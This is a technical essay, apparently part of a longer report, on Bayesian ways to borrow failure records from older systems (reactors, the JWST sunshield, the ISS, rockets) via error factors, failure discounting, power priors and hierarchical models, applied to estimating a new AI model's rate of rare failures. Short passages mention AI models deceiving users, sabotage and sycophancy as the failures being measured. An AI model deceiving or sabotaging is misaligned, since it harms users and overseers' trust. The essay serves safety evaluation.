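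In its training material, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses Gamma(1.58, 43.96 years) as a prior for how often an operating reactor loses outside power. The mean is one loss in about 28 years of operation. Ten years of operation without a loss would lower a plant's estimate to one in 34 years, and three losses in ten years would raise it to one in 12. A plant's own record soon changes the estimate because the prior has the weight of only 44 years of operation.

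EPRI (2013), the electricity industry's research institute, advises analysts to use as much of a plant's own history as they can and to turn to industry data where that history is too limited. Kaplan (1983), in *On a Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experiential Data*, proposed applying Bayes' theorem twice, first to build a generic distribution of failure rates and then to adapt it to one machine. If failure rates differ a lot across the machines used to build the generic distribution, it will be wide and the one machine's own data will count for more. Hierarchical models develop the same idea.

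### The sunshield study

A sunshield about the size of a tennis court keeps the James Webb Space Telescope's instruments cold. It has five thin layers that travel folded and must unfold correctly in space. In *Bayesian Approach for Reliability Assessment of Sunshield Deployment on JWST*, Kaminskiy, Evans and Gallo estimated before launch how likely the deployment was to go wrong.

Kaminskiy and colleagues had two sources of heritage data on spacecraft deployment failures. A NASA handbook listed 34 failures on US civil and military spacecraft launched between 1964 and 1997, when there were about 1,262 launches. The anomaly records of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center covered 123 missions from 1978 to 2009, and 19 of those had deployment anomalies. The first source implies a rate of 2.7% and the second 15.4%, probably in large part because they count failures differently. The handbook mostly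 lists failures that ended a mission, while the Goddard records include anomalies that operators worked around. Kaminskiy and colleagues chose the Goddard records as the more consistent set, which made their starting estimate almost six times as high as the handbook's rate.

The prior was Beta(19, 104), based on 19 missions with anomalies and 104 without. If engineers had deployed the sunshield ten times in tests without a failure, the posterior would be Beta(19, 114), which has a mean of 14.3% and a one-sided 90% upper limit of 18.2%.

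Kaminskiy and colleagues skipped the widening step. They counted the 123 missions as if each had been a deployment of the sunshield itself, although they describe the sunshield as a unique design. This is complete pooling, and it gives the tests very little influence on the estimate. One failure in the ten tests would raise the upper limit only from 18.2% to 19.1%. Without the heritage data, it would rise from 20.5% to 33.7%. Kaminskiy and colleagues call their estimate "rather robust" to the test results, but a safety analyst might not want an estimate that changes so little when one test in ten fails.

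If they had instead counted each old mission as a tenth of a mission, as a power prior with a weight of 0.1 does, ten clean tests would give a mean of 8.5% and an upper limit of about 16%. A single failure would raise the mean to 13%. Discounting makes the estimate more responsive to new tests, but here it also makes it more optimistic, because the old record is worse than the new one. In the running example, the old AI model's record is clean, so discounting it raises the upper bound. Discounting old data therefore makes an estimate more cautious only when the old data are reassuring.

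The recipe also fails when the old record contains no failures. For the old AI model's 100,000 runs, it would give Beta(0, 100,000), which is not a valid probability distribution, and adding failure-free runs of the new model would not make it valid. The running example avoids this by starting from a uniform prior, which in effect adds one failure and one success.

### Error factors and the applicability of old data

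Analysts usually widen a prior by attaching an error factor, the ratio of a distribution's 95th percentile to its median. If the median failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the error factor is 10, the analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that the rate is above 1 in 10,000. Engineers usually pair the error factor with a lognormal distribution, in which the natural logarithm of the failure rate follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that curve is the natural logarithm of the error factor, divided by 1.645.

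Hatfield, Hark and Stott (2016), in *Pitfalls and Precautions when using Predicted Failure Data for Quantitative Analysis*, give a table from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center that sets the error factor according to how applicable the data are to a new launch vehicle:

| Source of the failure rate | Same component | Similar component |
|---|---|---|
| Other launch vehicles | 3 | 4 |
| Other aerospace systems | 5 | 6 |
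| Other industries | 6 | 7 |
| Handbook prediction for new hardware | 8 | 9 |

Estimates from the engineering judgment of non-experts rank below these, with an error factor of 10 if the non-experts documented their process and 15 if they did not. Analysts use the table only when they have a single number and no information about its spread. Al Hassan and Novack, in *Data Applicability of Heritage and New Hardware*, describe a similar ranking that also considers operating conditions such as vibration, noise and shock. They note that engineers modify most heritage hardware to fit a new vehicle, which changes its failure rate.

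In the running example, an analyst might take the old model's posterior mean under a uniform prior, 1 in 100,000, as the new AI model's median failure rate. With an error factor of 3, the 95% upper bound after the new model's 3,000 failure-free runs is about 2.9 in 100,000, the same as with complete pooling. With an error factor of 10, which the table assigns to the documented judgment of non-experts, the bound is about 7.6 in 100,000. That is still about one-thirteenth of the bound from the new model's runs alone, which is 100 in 100,000.

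Widening a distribution with an error factor also keeps the same median, so it allows for scatter around the old estimate but doesn't correct an estimate that is too low. Such underestimates can be large. Hatfield and colleagues modeled a hypothetical circuit twice, once with failure rates predicted from a military handbook and once with rates from databases of observed failures. The predicted rates gave a risk of 1 in 2.1 million, and the observed rates gave 1 in 197,000, about 11 times higher.

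The gap was much larger for some parts. The observed failure rate for transistors was 2.7 times the prediction, but for one type of microchip it was 119 times. Hatfield and colleagues had given the predictions an error factor of 8, and for three of the five types of part the observed rate was more than eight times the predicted one. If the error factor had been right, each type would have had at most a 5% chance of exceeding its prediction by that much. They think handbook predictions are too low because the handbooks leave out manufacturing, assembly and operation, which often determine how reliable a part is.

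### Counting a fixed failure as a fraction

Heritage records often contain failures whose causes engineers have since fixed. Counting such a failure in full seems to overstate the new design's risk, but ignoring it means assuming that the fix worked. Failure discounting is a compromise in which the analyst counts the failure as a fraction of one failure and reduces that fraction as more tests are completed without the same cause recurring.

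*The Effect of Discounting Failures and Weighting Data* (Woods, 1990) describes two ways to set the fraction of a failure that still counts. In one, the analyst removes a fixed share of the failure's remaining value each time a set number of tests succeed. In the other, the fraction is the upper confidence limit on the probability that the same cause produces another failure. After n tests without a recurrence, that limit at 90% confidence is 1 − 0.1^(1/n), which is 0.9 after one test, 0.68 after two and 0.21 after ten.

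ReliaSoft's *Failure Discounting*, a page from a software company's reference manual, applies the second method to an invented series of 22 launches. The first launch fails from cause 1, which engineers then fix. Launches 2 and 3 also fail, but from other causes, so they count as successes for cause 1. The method skips one launch before it starts counting successes, so the first failure still counts as 1 after launch 2, then as 0.9 after launch 3, 0.684 after launch 4, and 0.109 by launch 22. If a cause recurs, its value goes back to 1.

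Seven of the 22 launches failed, or 32%. After discounting, the seven failures add up to 1.507, which gives a failure probability of 6.8%. The lower estimate may be fair if the fixes worked, and the run of successes from launch 7 to launch 16 suggests that some did.

The same table also shows that the method's estimates can be too optimistic. After six launches, five have failed, yet the calculated reliability is 59%. This is partly because a repeated failure resets the count for its cause to 1 instead of adding a second failure, so causes 2 and 3 have each caused two failures but count once. After launch 16, the calculated reliability is 96.4%, but two of the next six launches fail from new causes. If the reliability were 96.4%, the chance of two or more failures in six launches would be about 2%. The launches are invented, so they are not evidence about real rockets, but they show that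 discounting raises the estimate when known causes are fixed without allowing for new ones. Owens and de Weck similarly note that a design change meant to remove one failure cause adds uncertainty because it may introduce others.

Woods tested discounting in simulations where the true reliability was known. Each simulated system had five failure causes and went through ten phases of testing and repair. Woods repeated each case 500 times. Frequent discounting, such as after every successful test, made the estimates too optimistic, especially in models that pool the data from all phases. Waiting for at least five successes between discounts substantially reduced the problem.

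NASA developed its own method for discounting failure records in Bayesian analysis. In an MIT master's thesis, *Failure record discounting in Bayesian analysis in Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, Lekkakos (2006) varied the method's assumptions in a case study and found that it can produce failure distributions that are both optimistic and too narrow. In the invented launch example, a uniform prior and all seven failures in 22 launches give a posterior mean of 33%, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. Counting only 1.507 failures lowers the mean to 10% and the standard deviation to 6 points. For a fixed number of trials, the distribution narrows as it moves toward zero, so discounting old failures makes the estimate look more certain without any new data.

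Lekkakos proposed linear pooling, a weighted average of two distributions, one with discounting and one without. If the two posteriors for the launches get equal weight, the average has a mean of 22% and a standard deviation of 14 points. It is wider than either posterior because it includes the disagreement over whether the fixes worked. This seems a clear improvement, but someone still has to choose the weights, and Lekkakos has the final decision depend on the decision maker's attitude to risk.

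### How accurate were the space station's priors?

The International Space Station provides a rare check on these methods because engineers estimated failure rates for its replaceable components in advance and then recorded more than a decade of operation. Owens, Piontek and colleagues (2020) report in *More Data Needed for Failure Rate Estimation, Validation, and Uncertainty Reduction* that, of the components whose estimates engineers had updated, about 85% proved more reliable than expected and 15% less reliable.

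The initial failure rate estimates for life-support components were less accurate. They were too high for about half of the components and too low for 18%. The current rate is less than half the original for a quarter of the components and more than double it for 12%. The true errors may be larger, because the current estimates still include the initial guesses, which pull them toward the original values.

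The initial estimates were single numbers, so analysts had to decide how much uncertainty to add. Owens and colleagues compared four ways of doing this:

- Give every component the same error factor, as the space station program does.
- Give every component the same ratio of variance to expected failure rate.
- Give every component the same variance.
- Ignore the initial estimate and use the Jeffreys prior, a standard prior that starts from half a failure and no operating time.

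They simulated ten years of continuous testing on a component that fails on average once every 2.5 years, and four failures occurred. They then calculated how far off each method would be if the initial estimate had been wrong by a factor of five:

| Method | Initial rate 5 times too low | Initial rate 5 times too high |
|---|---|---|
| Same error factor (4) | 44% too low | 18% too high |
| Same variance-to-rate ratio | 16% too low | 78% too high |
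| Same variance | 4% too low | 219% too high |
| Jeffreys prior | 12.5% too high | 12.5% too high |

The space station program's method is the worst of the four at correcting an estimate that is too optimistic. An error factor of 4 corresponds to a gamma prior with α of about 0.97, so every prior counts as roughly one past failure. The lower the expected failure rate, the more operating time that one failure represents, and the more evidence it takes to change the estimate. A prior with a rate five times too low counts as 12 years of operation and outweighs the ten-year test, while one with a rate five times too high counts as only six months.

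This is especially awkward for rare failures in AI models. With an error factor of 4 and an expected rate of 1 in 100,000, the prior would carry as much weight as about 97,000 runs, nearly as many as the old model completed. An analyst who meant this prior to express doubt about the old record would have discounted it by only 3%.

The optimistic prior also produced the narrowest posterior of all the cases, and the true rate lay outside its 80% interval. For this reason, Owens and colleagues warn against following any one method blindly. Their simulated test produced exactly the expected number of failures, so a real test could turn out better or worse.

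Ignoring the initial estimates also has a drawback. For a hypothetical 1,100-day mission to Mars, the Jeffreys prior would require 6,167 kg of life-support spares, compared with 4,673 kg with equal error factors. An engineer can weigh the extra 1.5 tonnes against the risk of running out of parts. For an AI developer, ignoring the old record mainly means longer testing or a later release.

### Why hardware is easier

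*Reliability Assessment via Combining Data from Similar Systems* (2025) describes a method that calculates how similar two systems are from their lists of parts, with adjustments from experts for operating conditions. A regression on the failure data then estimates how much similarity matters. *A Bayesian Framework for Analysis of Pseudo-Spatial Models of Comparable Engineered Systems* (Ndu, 2017) relies more on expert judgment. Ndu asked experts how similar nine spacecraft were, turned their answers into distances on a kind of map, and predicted a spacecraft's anomalies from its neighbors.

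In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) give a reason for each discount. They divide a hypothetical new rocket into seven design elements, such as engines and stage separation, and credit each with up to ten past flights. The upper-stage engines get credit for five flights because they have flown on other rockets, with one design failure and many successes since. The new first-stage engines get none. These credits lower the estimated chance of failure on the first flight from 13.4% to about 9%. A reader who disagrees with the credit for one element can change it without changing the others.

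An AI developer can list the training data, tools and monitoring software that two models share. But nobody knows how much each of these contributes to the rate of deception or sabotage, so there is no obvious way to decide how much each shared element should count toward applying one model's record to the other.

Knowing why past failures happened also helps justify discounting them. Kaminskiy and colleagues could sort 53 deployment failures by component and cause, and an engineer who redesigns a hinge that jammed can test the new one. A developer, however, can train a model to stop deceiving users without knowing why it did so, and the same training may change how the model behaves elsewhere. The case for counting each old failure as a fraction of a failure is then much weaker, because it depends on knowing that the fix removed the cause.

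AI developers do have one large advantage, which is that runs are cheap, whereas ten deployments of a sunshield are a serious test program.

Even with known parts and causes, engineers have often been too optimistic about new rockets. Cross and Vesely counted 15 failures in 151 first and second flights of new launch vehicles since 1980, all from developers with at least five earlier successes. They say standard risk models had predicted far fewer failures because those models describe a mature vehicle whose early faults engineers have already found. Many of the vehicles counted as new were existing rockets with a significant change, such as a different engine or upper stage. When assessing a new rocket, Cross and Vesely did not count past flights as evidence of its avionics' reliability, partly because its software would be unique.

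## Power priors: the mathematics of discounting old data

The power prior turns the practice of counting an old record as a fraction of its size into a general formula. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, define it as

π(θ | D0, a0) ∝ L(θ | D0)^a0 × π0(θ)

Here D0 is the old data and L(θ | D0) is their likelihood. The initial prior, π0(θ), describes what the analyst believed before seeing the old or new data. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the result still needs rescaling. The exponent a0 is the discount weight. When a0 = 1, the formula is Bayes' theorem, and the old model's posterior becomes the new model's prior. When a0 = 0, the old data have no effect.

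The likelihood of independent runs is a product with one factor per run, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per run. Raising the old data's likelihood to the power a0 multiplies every term by a0, so each old run counts as only a fraction a0 of a run.

### The pass/fail case

If the old model failed x0 times in n0 runs, the likelihood is θ^x0 × (1 − θ)^(n0 − x0), and raising it to the power a0 multiplies both exponents by a0. With a uniform initial prior, the power prior is Beta(1 + a0·x0, 1 + a0·(n0 − x0)). Updating on the new model's runs adds its failures to the first parameter and its successes to the second, without discounting, as in the general formula in *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026).

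In the running example, the old model has 100,000 clean runs and the new one has 3,000, so the posterior is Beta(1, 3,001 + 100,000·a0) and the 95% upper bound is about 3/(3,001 + 100,000·a0). The table also covers the conflict case, where the new model fails 3 times in its 3,000 runs. Rates are per 100,000 runs.

| a0 | Old runs counted | Upper bound, no new failures | Posterior mean, 3 new failures |
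|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 50,000 | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 23 | 31 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 75 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 133 |

The estimate depends largely on the weight, and a small weight can be misleading when the old record is long. At any weight above 0.03, the old runs outnumber the new ones even after discounting, so an analyst who gives the old record a weight of 0.05 is still relying mostly on data from the old model.

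A power prior that counts every old run as a tenth of a run differs slightly from keeping a random tenth of the runs. If the old runs contain no failures, the two methods give identical answers. If they contain one failure, the random tenth would include it 10% of the time, while the power prior would always count a tenth of a failure. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (Reznik, 2026) shows that discounting the whole record predicts new data better on average than giving full weight to a subset of the same effective size.

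Like an error factor, the power prior adds uncertainty without correcting for bias. At a0 = 0.1, ten failures in 100,000 runs count as one failure in 10,000, which is the same rate. An analyst who expects the new model to be worse can't express that through a0 and has to change the initial prior or adjust the old counts.

### In what sense the compromise is optimal

Ibrahim, Chen and colleagues, in *The Power Prior*, cite a 2003 proof by Ibrahim, Chen and Sinha as the formal justification for the method. Let f0 be the posterior that ignores the old data and f1 the posterior that pools them completely. The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(g, f), which measures how far a distribution g is from a distribution f. It is the average of log(g/f), taken over values drawn from g. For a fixed a0, the power prior's posterior is the distribution g that minimizes

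(1 − a0) × KL(g, f0) + a0 × KL(g, f1)

This holds because the two logarithms combine into a single divergence between g and the product f0^(1 − a0) × f1^a0, apart from a constant. That divergence is smallest when g equals the rescaled product. Since f0 is proportional to the new likelihood times the initial prior, and f1 has the old likelihood as an extra factor, the product contains the old likelihood raised to the power a0. In the running example, f0 is proportional to (1 − θ)^3,000 and f1 to (1 − θ)^103,000, so the product is proportional to (1 − θ)^(3,000 + 100,000·a0).

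This justification is limited, because the weight a0 is part of the quantity being minimized and the result therefore can't help anyone choose it. Reznik likewise notes that the proof establishes the form of the borrowing but not the amount.

The form also depends on the direction of the divergence. Replacing KL(g, f) with KL(f, g), which averages over f instead of g, makes the ordinary weighted average of f0 and f1 optimal. This is the linear pooling Lekkakos proposed for failure records. With equal weights, the power prior gives an upper bound of 5.7 in 100,000, while linear pooling gives 77 in 100,000. A geometric average is small wherever either distribution is small, so a low probability in the pooled posterior can be almost enough to rule out high failure rates. An ordinary average keeps half of the probability that the new-only posterior gives to those rates.

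Anthropic's wording leaves open two meanings of "weight". It could be the share of the old runs to count, as in a power prior, or the probability that the old record applies at all, as in linear pooling. If the analyst is worried about a break between versions, linear pooling seems closer to what they mean, and the power prior is far too optimistic.

### Why an unknown weight needs a normalizing constant

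Analysts who don't want to choose a0 can give it a prior of its own, π(a0), and estimate it along with θ. In their original version, Ibrahim and Chen multiplied the power prior formula by π(a0). The trouble is that the result no longer has the prior on a0 that the analyst chose. Integrating over θ leaves π(a0) × c(a0), where

c(a0) = ∫ L(θ | D0)^a0 × π0(θ) dθ

When a0 is fixed, c(a0) is a constant that cancels in the rescaling, but when a0 can vary, c(a0) makes some weights more probable than others before the new data are seen.

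For the old model's clean record and a uniform initial prior, c(a0) is 1/(1 + 100,000·a0), which falls from 1 at a0 = 0 to about 1 in 100,000 at a0 = 1. With a uniform prior on a0, the old data alone lower its mean from 0.50 to 0.09 and put half of the probability below 0.0032. The longer the old record, the more strongly this version discounts it, even if the new model is identical to the old one. *On the normalized power prior* (de Carvalho and Ibrahim, 2020) shows that c(a0) always falls as a0 rises when the data are discrete, as failure counts are.

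Ye, Han and colleagues point out a second fault in *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis*: the answer can depend on how the analyst writes the likelihood. Suppose the old record contained one failure in 100,000 runs. The analyst could use the probability of that exact sequence, or the probability of one failure anywhere in the sequence, which is 100,000 times larger. Both carry the same information about θ. But the power prior raises the likelihood to the power a0, so the second version gains a factor of 100,000^a0, which makes large values of a0 look much more plausible.

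Ibrahim and Chen's example probably shows the first problem. They used a trial of the AIDS drug AZT with 823 patients as old data for a second trial with 183. The posterior mean of a0 was 0.02 with a prior mean of 0.50, and only 0.53 with a prior mean of 0.99. Some of the drop may reflect real differences between the trials, but the missing constant also lowers the posterior mean. The 95% interval for the treatment effect excluded zero only with the 0.99 prior. Ibrahim and Chen recommend against relying on a single prior for a0.

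The remedy is to divide by c(a0), which gives the normalized power prior:

π(θ, a0 | D0) = L(θ | D0)^a0 × π0(θ) × π(a0) / c(a0)

For each weight, the part that depends on θ now integrates to 1, so integrating over θ leaves π(a0). The old data alone therefore can't change the prior on the weight. Any constant in front of the likelihood cancels because it appears in both the numerator and c(a0).

After the new data D arrive, the posterior for the weight is proportional to π(a0) times the marginal likelihood:

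m(a0) = ∫ L(θ | D) × L(θ | D0)^a0 × π0(θ) dθ / c(a0)

The marginal likelihood of a weight a0 is the probability that a power prior with that weight would have given to the new data in advance. A weight therefore gains support when its prior would have predicted the new data well.

For complicated models, c(a0) has no simple formula, so de Carvalho and Ibrahim estimate it at a few weights and interpolate. c(a0) can also be infinite. Han, Ye and Wang (2022), in *A Study on the Power Parameter in Power Prior Bayesian Analysis*, show that some common initial priors with infinite total probability rule out the small values of a0 that an analyst needs when the records conflict. A uniform prior on a failure rate has total probability 1, so the running example allows every weight.

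### The normalized version on the running example

If the old data count as s = 100,000·a0 clean runs, the prior for the new model is Beta(1, 1 + s), and the probability that n new runs are all clean is (1 + s)/(1 + s + n). For the new model's 3,000 runs, that probability is 97% at a0 = 1, 94% at 0.5, 77% at 0.1 and 25% at 0.01. It becomes tiny only when a0 is close to zero.

A clean record therefore gives little evidence about whether the weight should be 0.1 or 1, although the resulting upper bounds differ eightfold. With a uniform prior on the weight a0, the two clean records raise its mean only from 0.50 to 0.53 and lower the probability that it is below 0.1 from 10% to 6%.

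Averaging over the remaining uncertainty about a0 gives an upper bound of about 10 in 100,000, the same as a fixed weight of 0.26. That weight is much lower than the mean of 0.53 because most of the probability of a high failure rate comes from the small weights. Fixing a0 at its mean would give a less cautious bound of 5.4 in 100,000.

The bound can still be wrong, because a new model with a true failure rate of 1 in 5,000 runs, twice the bound, could easily produce the same record of zero failures.

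In the conflict case, the new data do inform the weight. The marginal likelihood peaks near a0 = 0.01, where the new record has a probability of 11%. At that weight, the old record counts as about 1,000 runs. With a uniform prior on a0, the mean of a0 falls from 0.50 to about 0.055.

The posterior mean of θ also rises, from 3.9 in 100,000 under complete pooling to 67, and its upper bound rises from 7.5 to 158. The mean is still a third below the observed rate of 100 in 100,000, but it is much closer than the pooled estimate.

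The peak at 0.01 depends on the initial prior, so it is not evidence that the old record is 1% relevant. At a0 = 0, the uniform initial prior gives 3 failures in 3,000 runs the same probability as 2,000 failures, 1 in 3,001. Borrowing about 1,000 clean runs from the old record improves the prediction mainly because it rules out very high failure rates. A more sensible initial prior would rule them out without the old data, and the peak would move.

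### Why conflict lowers the weight but agreement barely raises it

This asymmetry is general. Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, prove that as the old and new records grow in a fixed ratio, r = n0/n, the posterior for a0 concentrates at zero if there is any fixed difference between them, but does not concentrate at one even if they agree perfectly.

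Both results follow from the shape of the posterior for large samples, which is roughly

π(a0) × √(r·a0 / (1 + r·a0)) × e^(−n·h(a0))

The function h(a0) is zero at a0 = 0, rises with a0 and is proportional to the square of the difference between the two estimates. If the estimates differ at all, the penalty on larger weights grows in proportion to n, so enough data will make it overwhelming. If they agree, h(a0) is zero everywhere and the last factor disappears, leaving the prior times a gently rising square root. That square root depends only on the ratio of the sample sizes, so more data can't concentrate the posterior around a single value of a0. For two matching records of equal length and a uniform prior on a0, the posterior mean is 0.58 however long the records are.

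Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2023), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, consider an old dataset of fixed size and a new one that grows without limit. If the prior on a0, the weight given to the old data, is Beta(p, q) and the two datasets give identical estimates, the posterior can move no closer to full weight than Beta(p + ½, q). With a uniform prior, the mean of a0 rises from 0.50 to at most 0.60. In a real example, two trials comparing the same pair of drugs for a bowel infection found risk ratios of 1.16 and 1.17, yet the posterior for a0 was still almost flat.

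Pawel and colleagues' explanation is that the weight describes variation between datasets, so the relevant unit of information is the dataset, not the individual observation. For normal data, a fixed a0 corresponds exactly to a fixed variance between sources in a hierarchical model. Two datasets provide only one comparison, which is too little to estimate a variance well. An AI developer with only one earlier model version has this problem however many runs it has logged.

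Statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect. Pawel and colleagues call the behavior undesirable and counterintuitive, though they still consider normalized power priors useful. Shen and colleagues think the criticism is misguided, because expecting a0 to concentrate at one means expecting two datasets to establish that they are exchangeable. They also prove that for normal data of any fixed size, the posterior for a0 puts more probability near one when the datasets match than when they differ.

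Reznik partly agrees with each. He thinks the collapse to zero is correct, because what matters is the number of old observations counted, a0 × n0, and under the best weight that number levels off at a finite value as the old record grows. In the conflict case, for example, if the old model had a million clean runs instead of 100,000, the marginal likelihood would peak at a0 = 0.001, which again counts about 1,000 runs.

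Reznik counts the weight's failure to reach one as a real loss, but by his formula the loss is small for a single failure rate. Using a weight of 0.5 when the two models are identical lowers the probability given to the whole new record by about 9%. Using full weight when the models differ causes a loss that keeps growing with the length of the old record. That seems a good reason for anyone with a very long old record to accept a method that always discounts somewhat.

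Discounting can also be too slow. Pawel and colleagues show that if the old record is fixed and the new estimate is perfectly precise but three standard errors away from the old one, the posterior for a0 is only slightly peaked, around 0.1. The collapse to zero that Shen and colleagues describe requires the old record to keep growing too, and a retired model's record usually doesn't grow.

### When neither record contains a failure

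Neither proof directly covers two clean records. Shen and colleagues measure the difference between pass/fail records in log odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)), and the estimate from a clean record is minus infinity. Pawel and colleagues start their pass/fail calculation from a Beta(0, 0) initial prior, which does not produce a valid distribution when there are no failures.

In the exact formula for the running example, (1 + s)/(1 + s + n) is close to r·a0/(1 + r·a0) for long records, which is the expression in Shen and colleagues' result without the square root. Clean records therefore move the weight a little further than ordinary matching records do, but the conclusion is the same. Multiplying both records by ten would leave the mean of a0 at 0.53. Extending only the new record to 100,000 clean runs would raise it to 0.63, and further clean runs could never raise it above 0.67.

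So when neither model has failed, the prior on a0 largely determines the answer. The table compares three priors, including Beta(1, 10), which favors small weights, and Beta(10, 1), which favors large ones. The last two columns are rates per 100,000 runs.

| Prior on a0 | Prior mean of a0 | Mean after two clean records | Upper bound, no new failures | Posterior mean, 3 new failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
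| Beta(1, 10) | 0.09 | 0.12 | 33 | 77 |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.53 | 10 | 67 |
| Beta(10, 1) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 3.2 | 4.5 |

With clean records, the upper bound varies tenfold depending on the prior for a0, and the data hardly change that prior. The analyst has replaced a judgment about a0 with a judgment about its distribution, which is no easier to defend.

The last row is more worrying. An analyst who is confident that the models are similar might choose Beta(10, 1) and expect the method to lower the weight on the old data if the new model turned out to be worse. After three failures in 3,000 runs, the mean weight would still be 0.88, and the estimated failure rate would be less than a twentieth of the observed rate. Beta(10, 1) gives weights near zero so little probability that three failures are not enough evidence to make them likely. Pawel and colleagues suggest a prior concentrated on larger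 weights as one way around the limit on pooling. For rare failures, such a prior can remove most of the protection that estimating the weight was supposed to provide.

The same dependence appears in a medical case with far more common outcomes. Shen and colleagues reanalyzed a trial of the lupus drug belimumab in 92 children, borrowing from trials in 1,125 adults. With a uniform prior on a0, the 95% interval for the treatment effect, on a log odds scale, was 0.12 to 0.83. With Beta(10, 1) it was 0.24 to 0.71. With Beta(1, 10) it was −0.13 to 1, which includes zero, meaning no effect.

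### Separate weights for several predecessors

A developer often has records from several earlier versions, and the most recent is usually the most relevant. Ibrahim and Chen give each old dataset its own weight, raise its likelihood to that power and multiply the results. For failure counts, this means adding up the discounted records. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 old runs came from the new model's immediate predecessor and the other 80,000 from the version before that. Weights of 0.5 and 0.1 would count them as 10,000 and 8,000 runs, and the new model's upper bound would be about 14 in 100,000.

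The datasets don't have to correspond to versions. Ye and colleagues suggest dividing data collected over a long period into several datasets, so that each is more uniform. A developer could split one model's record by month, or by whether the model had access to certain tools, and give more weight to the runs that most resemble the new model's intended use.

Estimating the separate weights is harder than choosing them. If every old record is clean, the probability of the new model's clean runs depends only on the total number of old runs counted after weighting. Ten thousand runs counted from the immediate predecessor predict the new record as well as ten thousand from an older version. The new data therefore can't show which predecessor should get more weight, and any preference between them has to come from the prior.

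Ye and colleagues use a single normalizing constant for all the old datasets together. Chen and colleagues calculate one for each dataset, which is easier for complicated models. But a product of separately normalized distributions is not itself normalized, so the old data can again change the prior on the weights. With two clean records of 50,000 runs each and uniform priors, the mean of each weight rises from 0.50 to 0.61 before anyone has tested the new model. This shift favors borrowing, the opposite of the original fault.

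Independent priors on the weights also ignore that if one predecessor is a poor guide, the others are more likely to be poor guides too. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes a version in which the weights come from a common distribution, so that evidence about one affects the rest. Shen, Psioda and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Connection Between the Normalized Power Prior and Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, calculate every weight from a single global weight. When the observations are equally noisy, a longer record gets a lower weight, because additional runs of an old version do not reduce the uncertainty about how much versions differ.

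## Hierarchical models: estimating how much versions differ

Records from only two versions give little evidence about how heavily to discount the older record. With records from several versions, an analyst can measure how much failure rates have changed between past versions and assume that the next change will be of similar size. A hierarchical model does this, and its estimate of the variation between versions determines the discount.

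The model applies partial pooling to the versions. Because failure rates tend to change by multiples, it draws each version's log failure rate from a common normal distribution:

log θ_v ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here θ_v is the failure rate of version v, μ is the average log failure rate across versions, and τ is the standard deviation of those log rates. If τ is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, about two thirds of versions fail at between half and twice the typical rate. Setting τ to zero gives complete pooling, and a very large τ gives no pooling.

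### A common mean or a random walk

The formula above makes a model from three releases ago as good a guide as the latest one. A random walk instead starts each version from the one before:

log θ_v ~ Normal(log θ_(v−1), τ²)

In a random walk, changes accumulate, so the variance of the difference between two versions k releases apart is kτ². Once the latest version's rate is known precisely, earlier versions provide only evidence about τ. In a model with a common mean, the typical difference between two versions is √2 × τ, however far apart they are.

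The rates that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 allow a rough comparison of the common-mean and random-walk assumptions. In eight of the nine categories of disallowed content (extremism had too few cases to use), rates typically differed by a factor of 1.7 between versions one or two releases apart, and by 2.5 between versions three releases apart. A common mean predicts a constant factor, while a random walk predicts 1.7, 2.2 and 2.6. Neither fits the data well, and only one pair of versions is three releases apart.

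*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) suggests that the answer depends on the kind of release. Across four major-version transitions, the newer model scored lower on 26 of 30 comparisons of undesirable traits such as sycophancy. Across three smaller steps, it scored lower on 12 of 22, about what chance would produce. A random walk with downward drift would fit the major-version transitions, and a common mean would fit the smaller steps. For a developer with many old versions, the random walk seems the safer default because it keeps many outdated records from outweighing the latest one.

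### How shrinkage follows

Suppose a version's own record gives an estimate y of its log failure rate, with variance s². If μ and τ are known, the best estimate of the log failure rate is

w × y + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The estimate for each version comes from multiplying two bell curves, one for the version's own data and one for the distribution of versions. The estimate is the average of the two curves' means, each weighted by its curve's precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. Versions with short records have less precise data, so their estimates move furthest toward the mean across versions.

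In the conflict case, the new model fails 3 times in 3,000 runs. The variance of a log failure rate estimated from x failures is about 1/x, so s² is about 0.33. If earlier versions center on 1 failure in 100,000 runs and τ is 0.69, then w is 0.59 and the estimate is 15 failures in 100,000, compared with an observed rate of 100 and a completely pooled estimate of 3.9. The observed rate is about five standard deviations from what the hierarchical model predicts, which is good reason to doubt that τ is only 0.69.

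### The most an old record can be worth

For normal data, the link between τ and the power prior's discount weight is exact. Let y0 be the old model's estimated log failure rate and s0² its variance. Under a random walk, the new model's log rate equals the old model's plus an independent change with variance τ². The variances add, so the prior for the new model's log rate is centered on y0 with variance s0² + τ².

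A power prior with a flat initial prior multiplies the old log-likelihood, −(y0 − log θ)²/(2·s0²), by a0. That leaves the center at y0 and changes the variance to s0²/a0. The two priors are the same when s0²/a0 = s0² + τ², which gives

a0 = s0² / (s0² + τ²)

As the old model's record grows, s0² shrinks and the weight falls toward zero. The precision of the borrowed information, 1/(s0² + τ²), rises but never exceeds 1/τ². If the versions share a common mean and there is only one predecessor, this limit is half as high, because both versions vary around that mean. With K well-measured predecessors, the limit is 1/(τ²(1 + 1/K)), so data from another version help more than further runs of a version that is already well measured.

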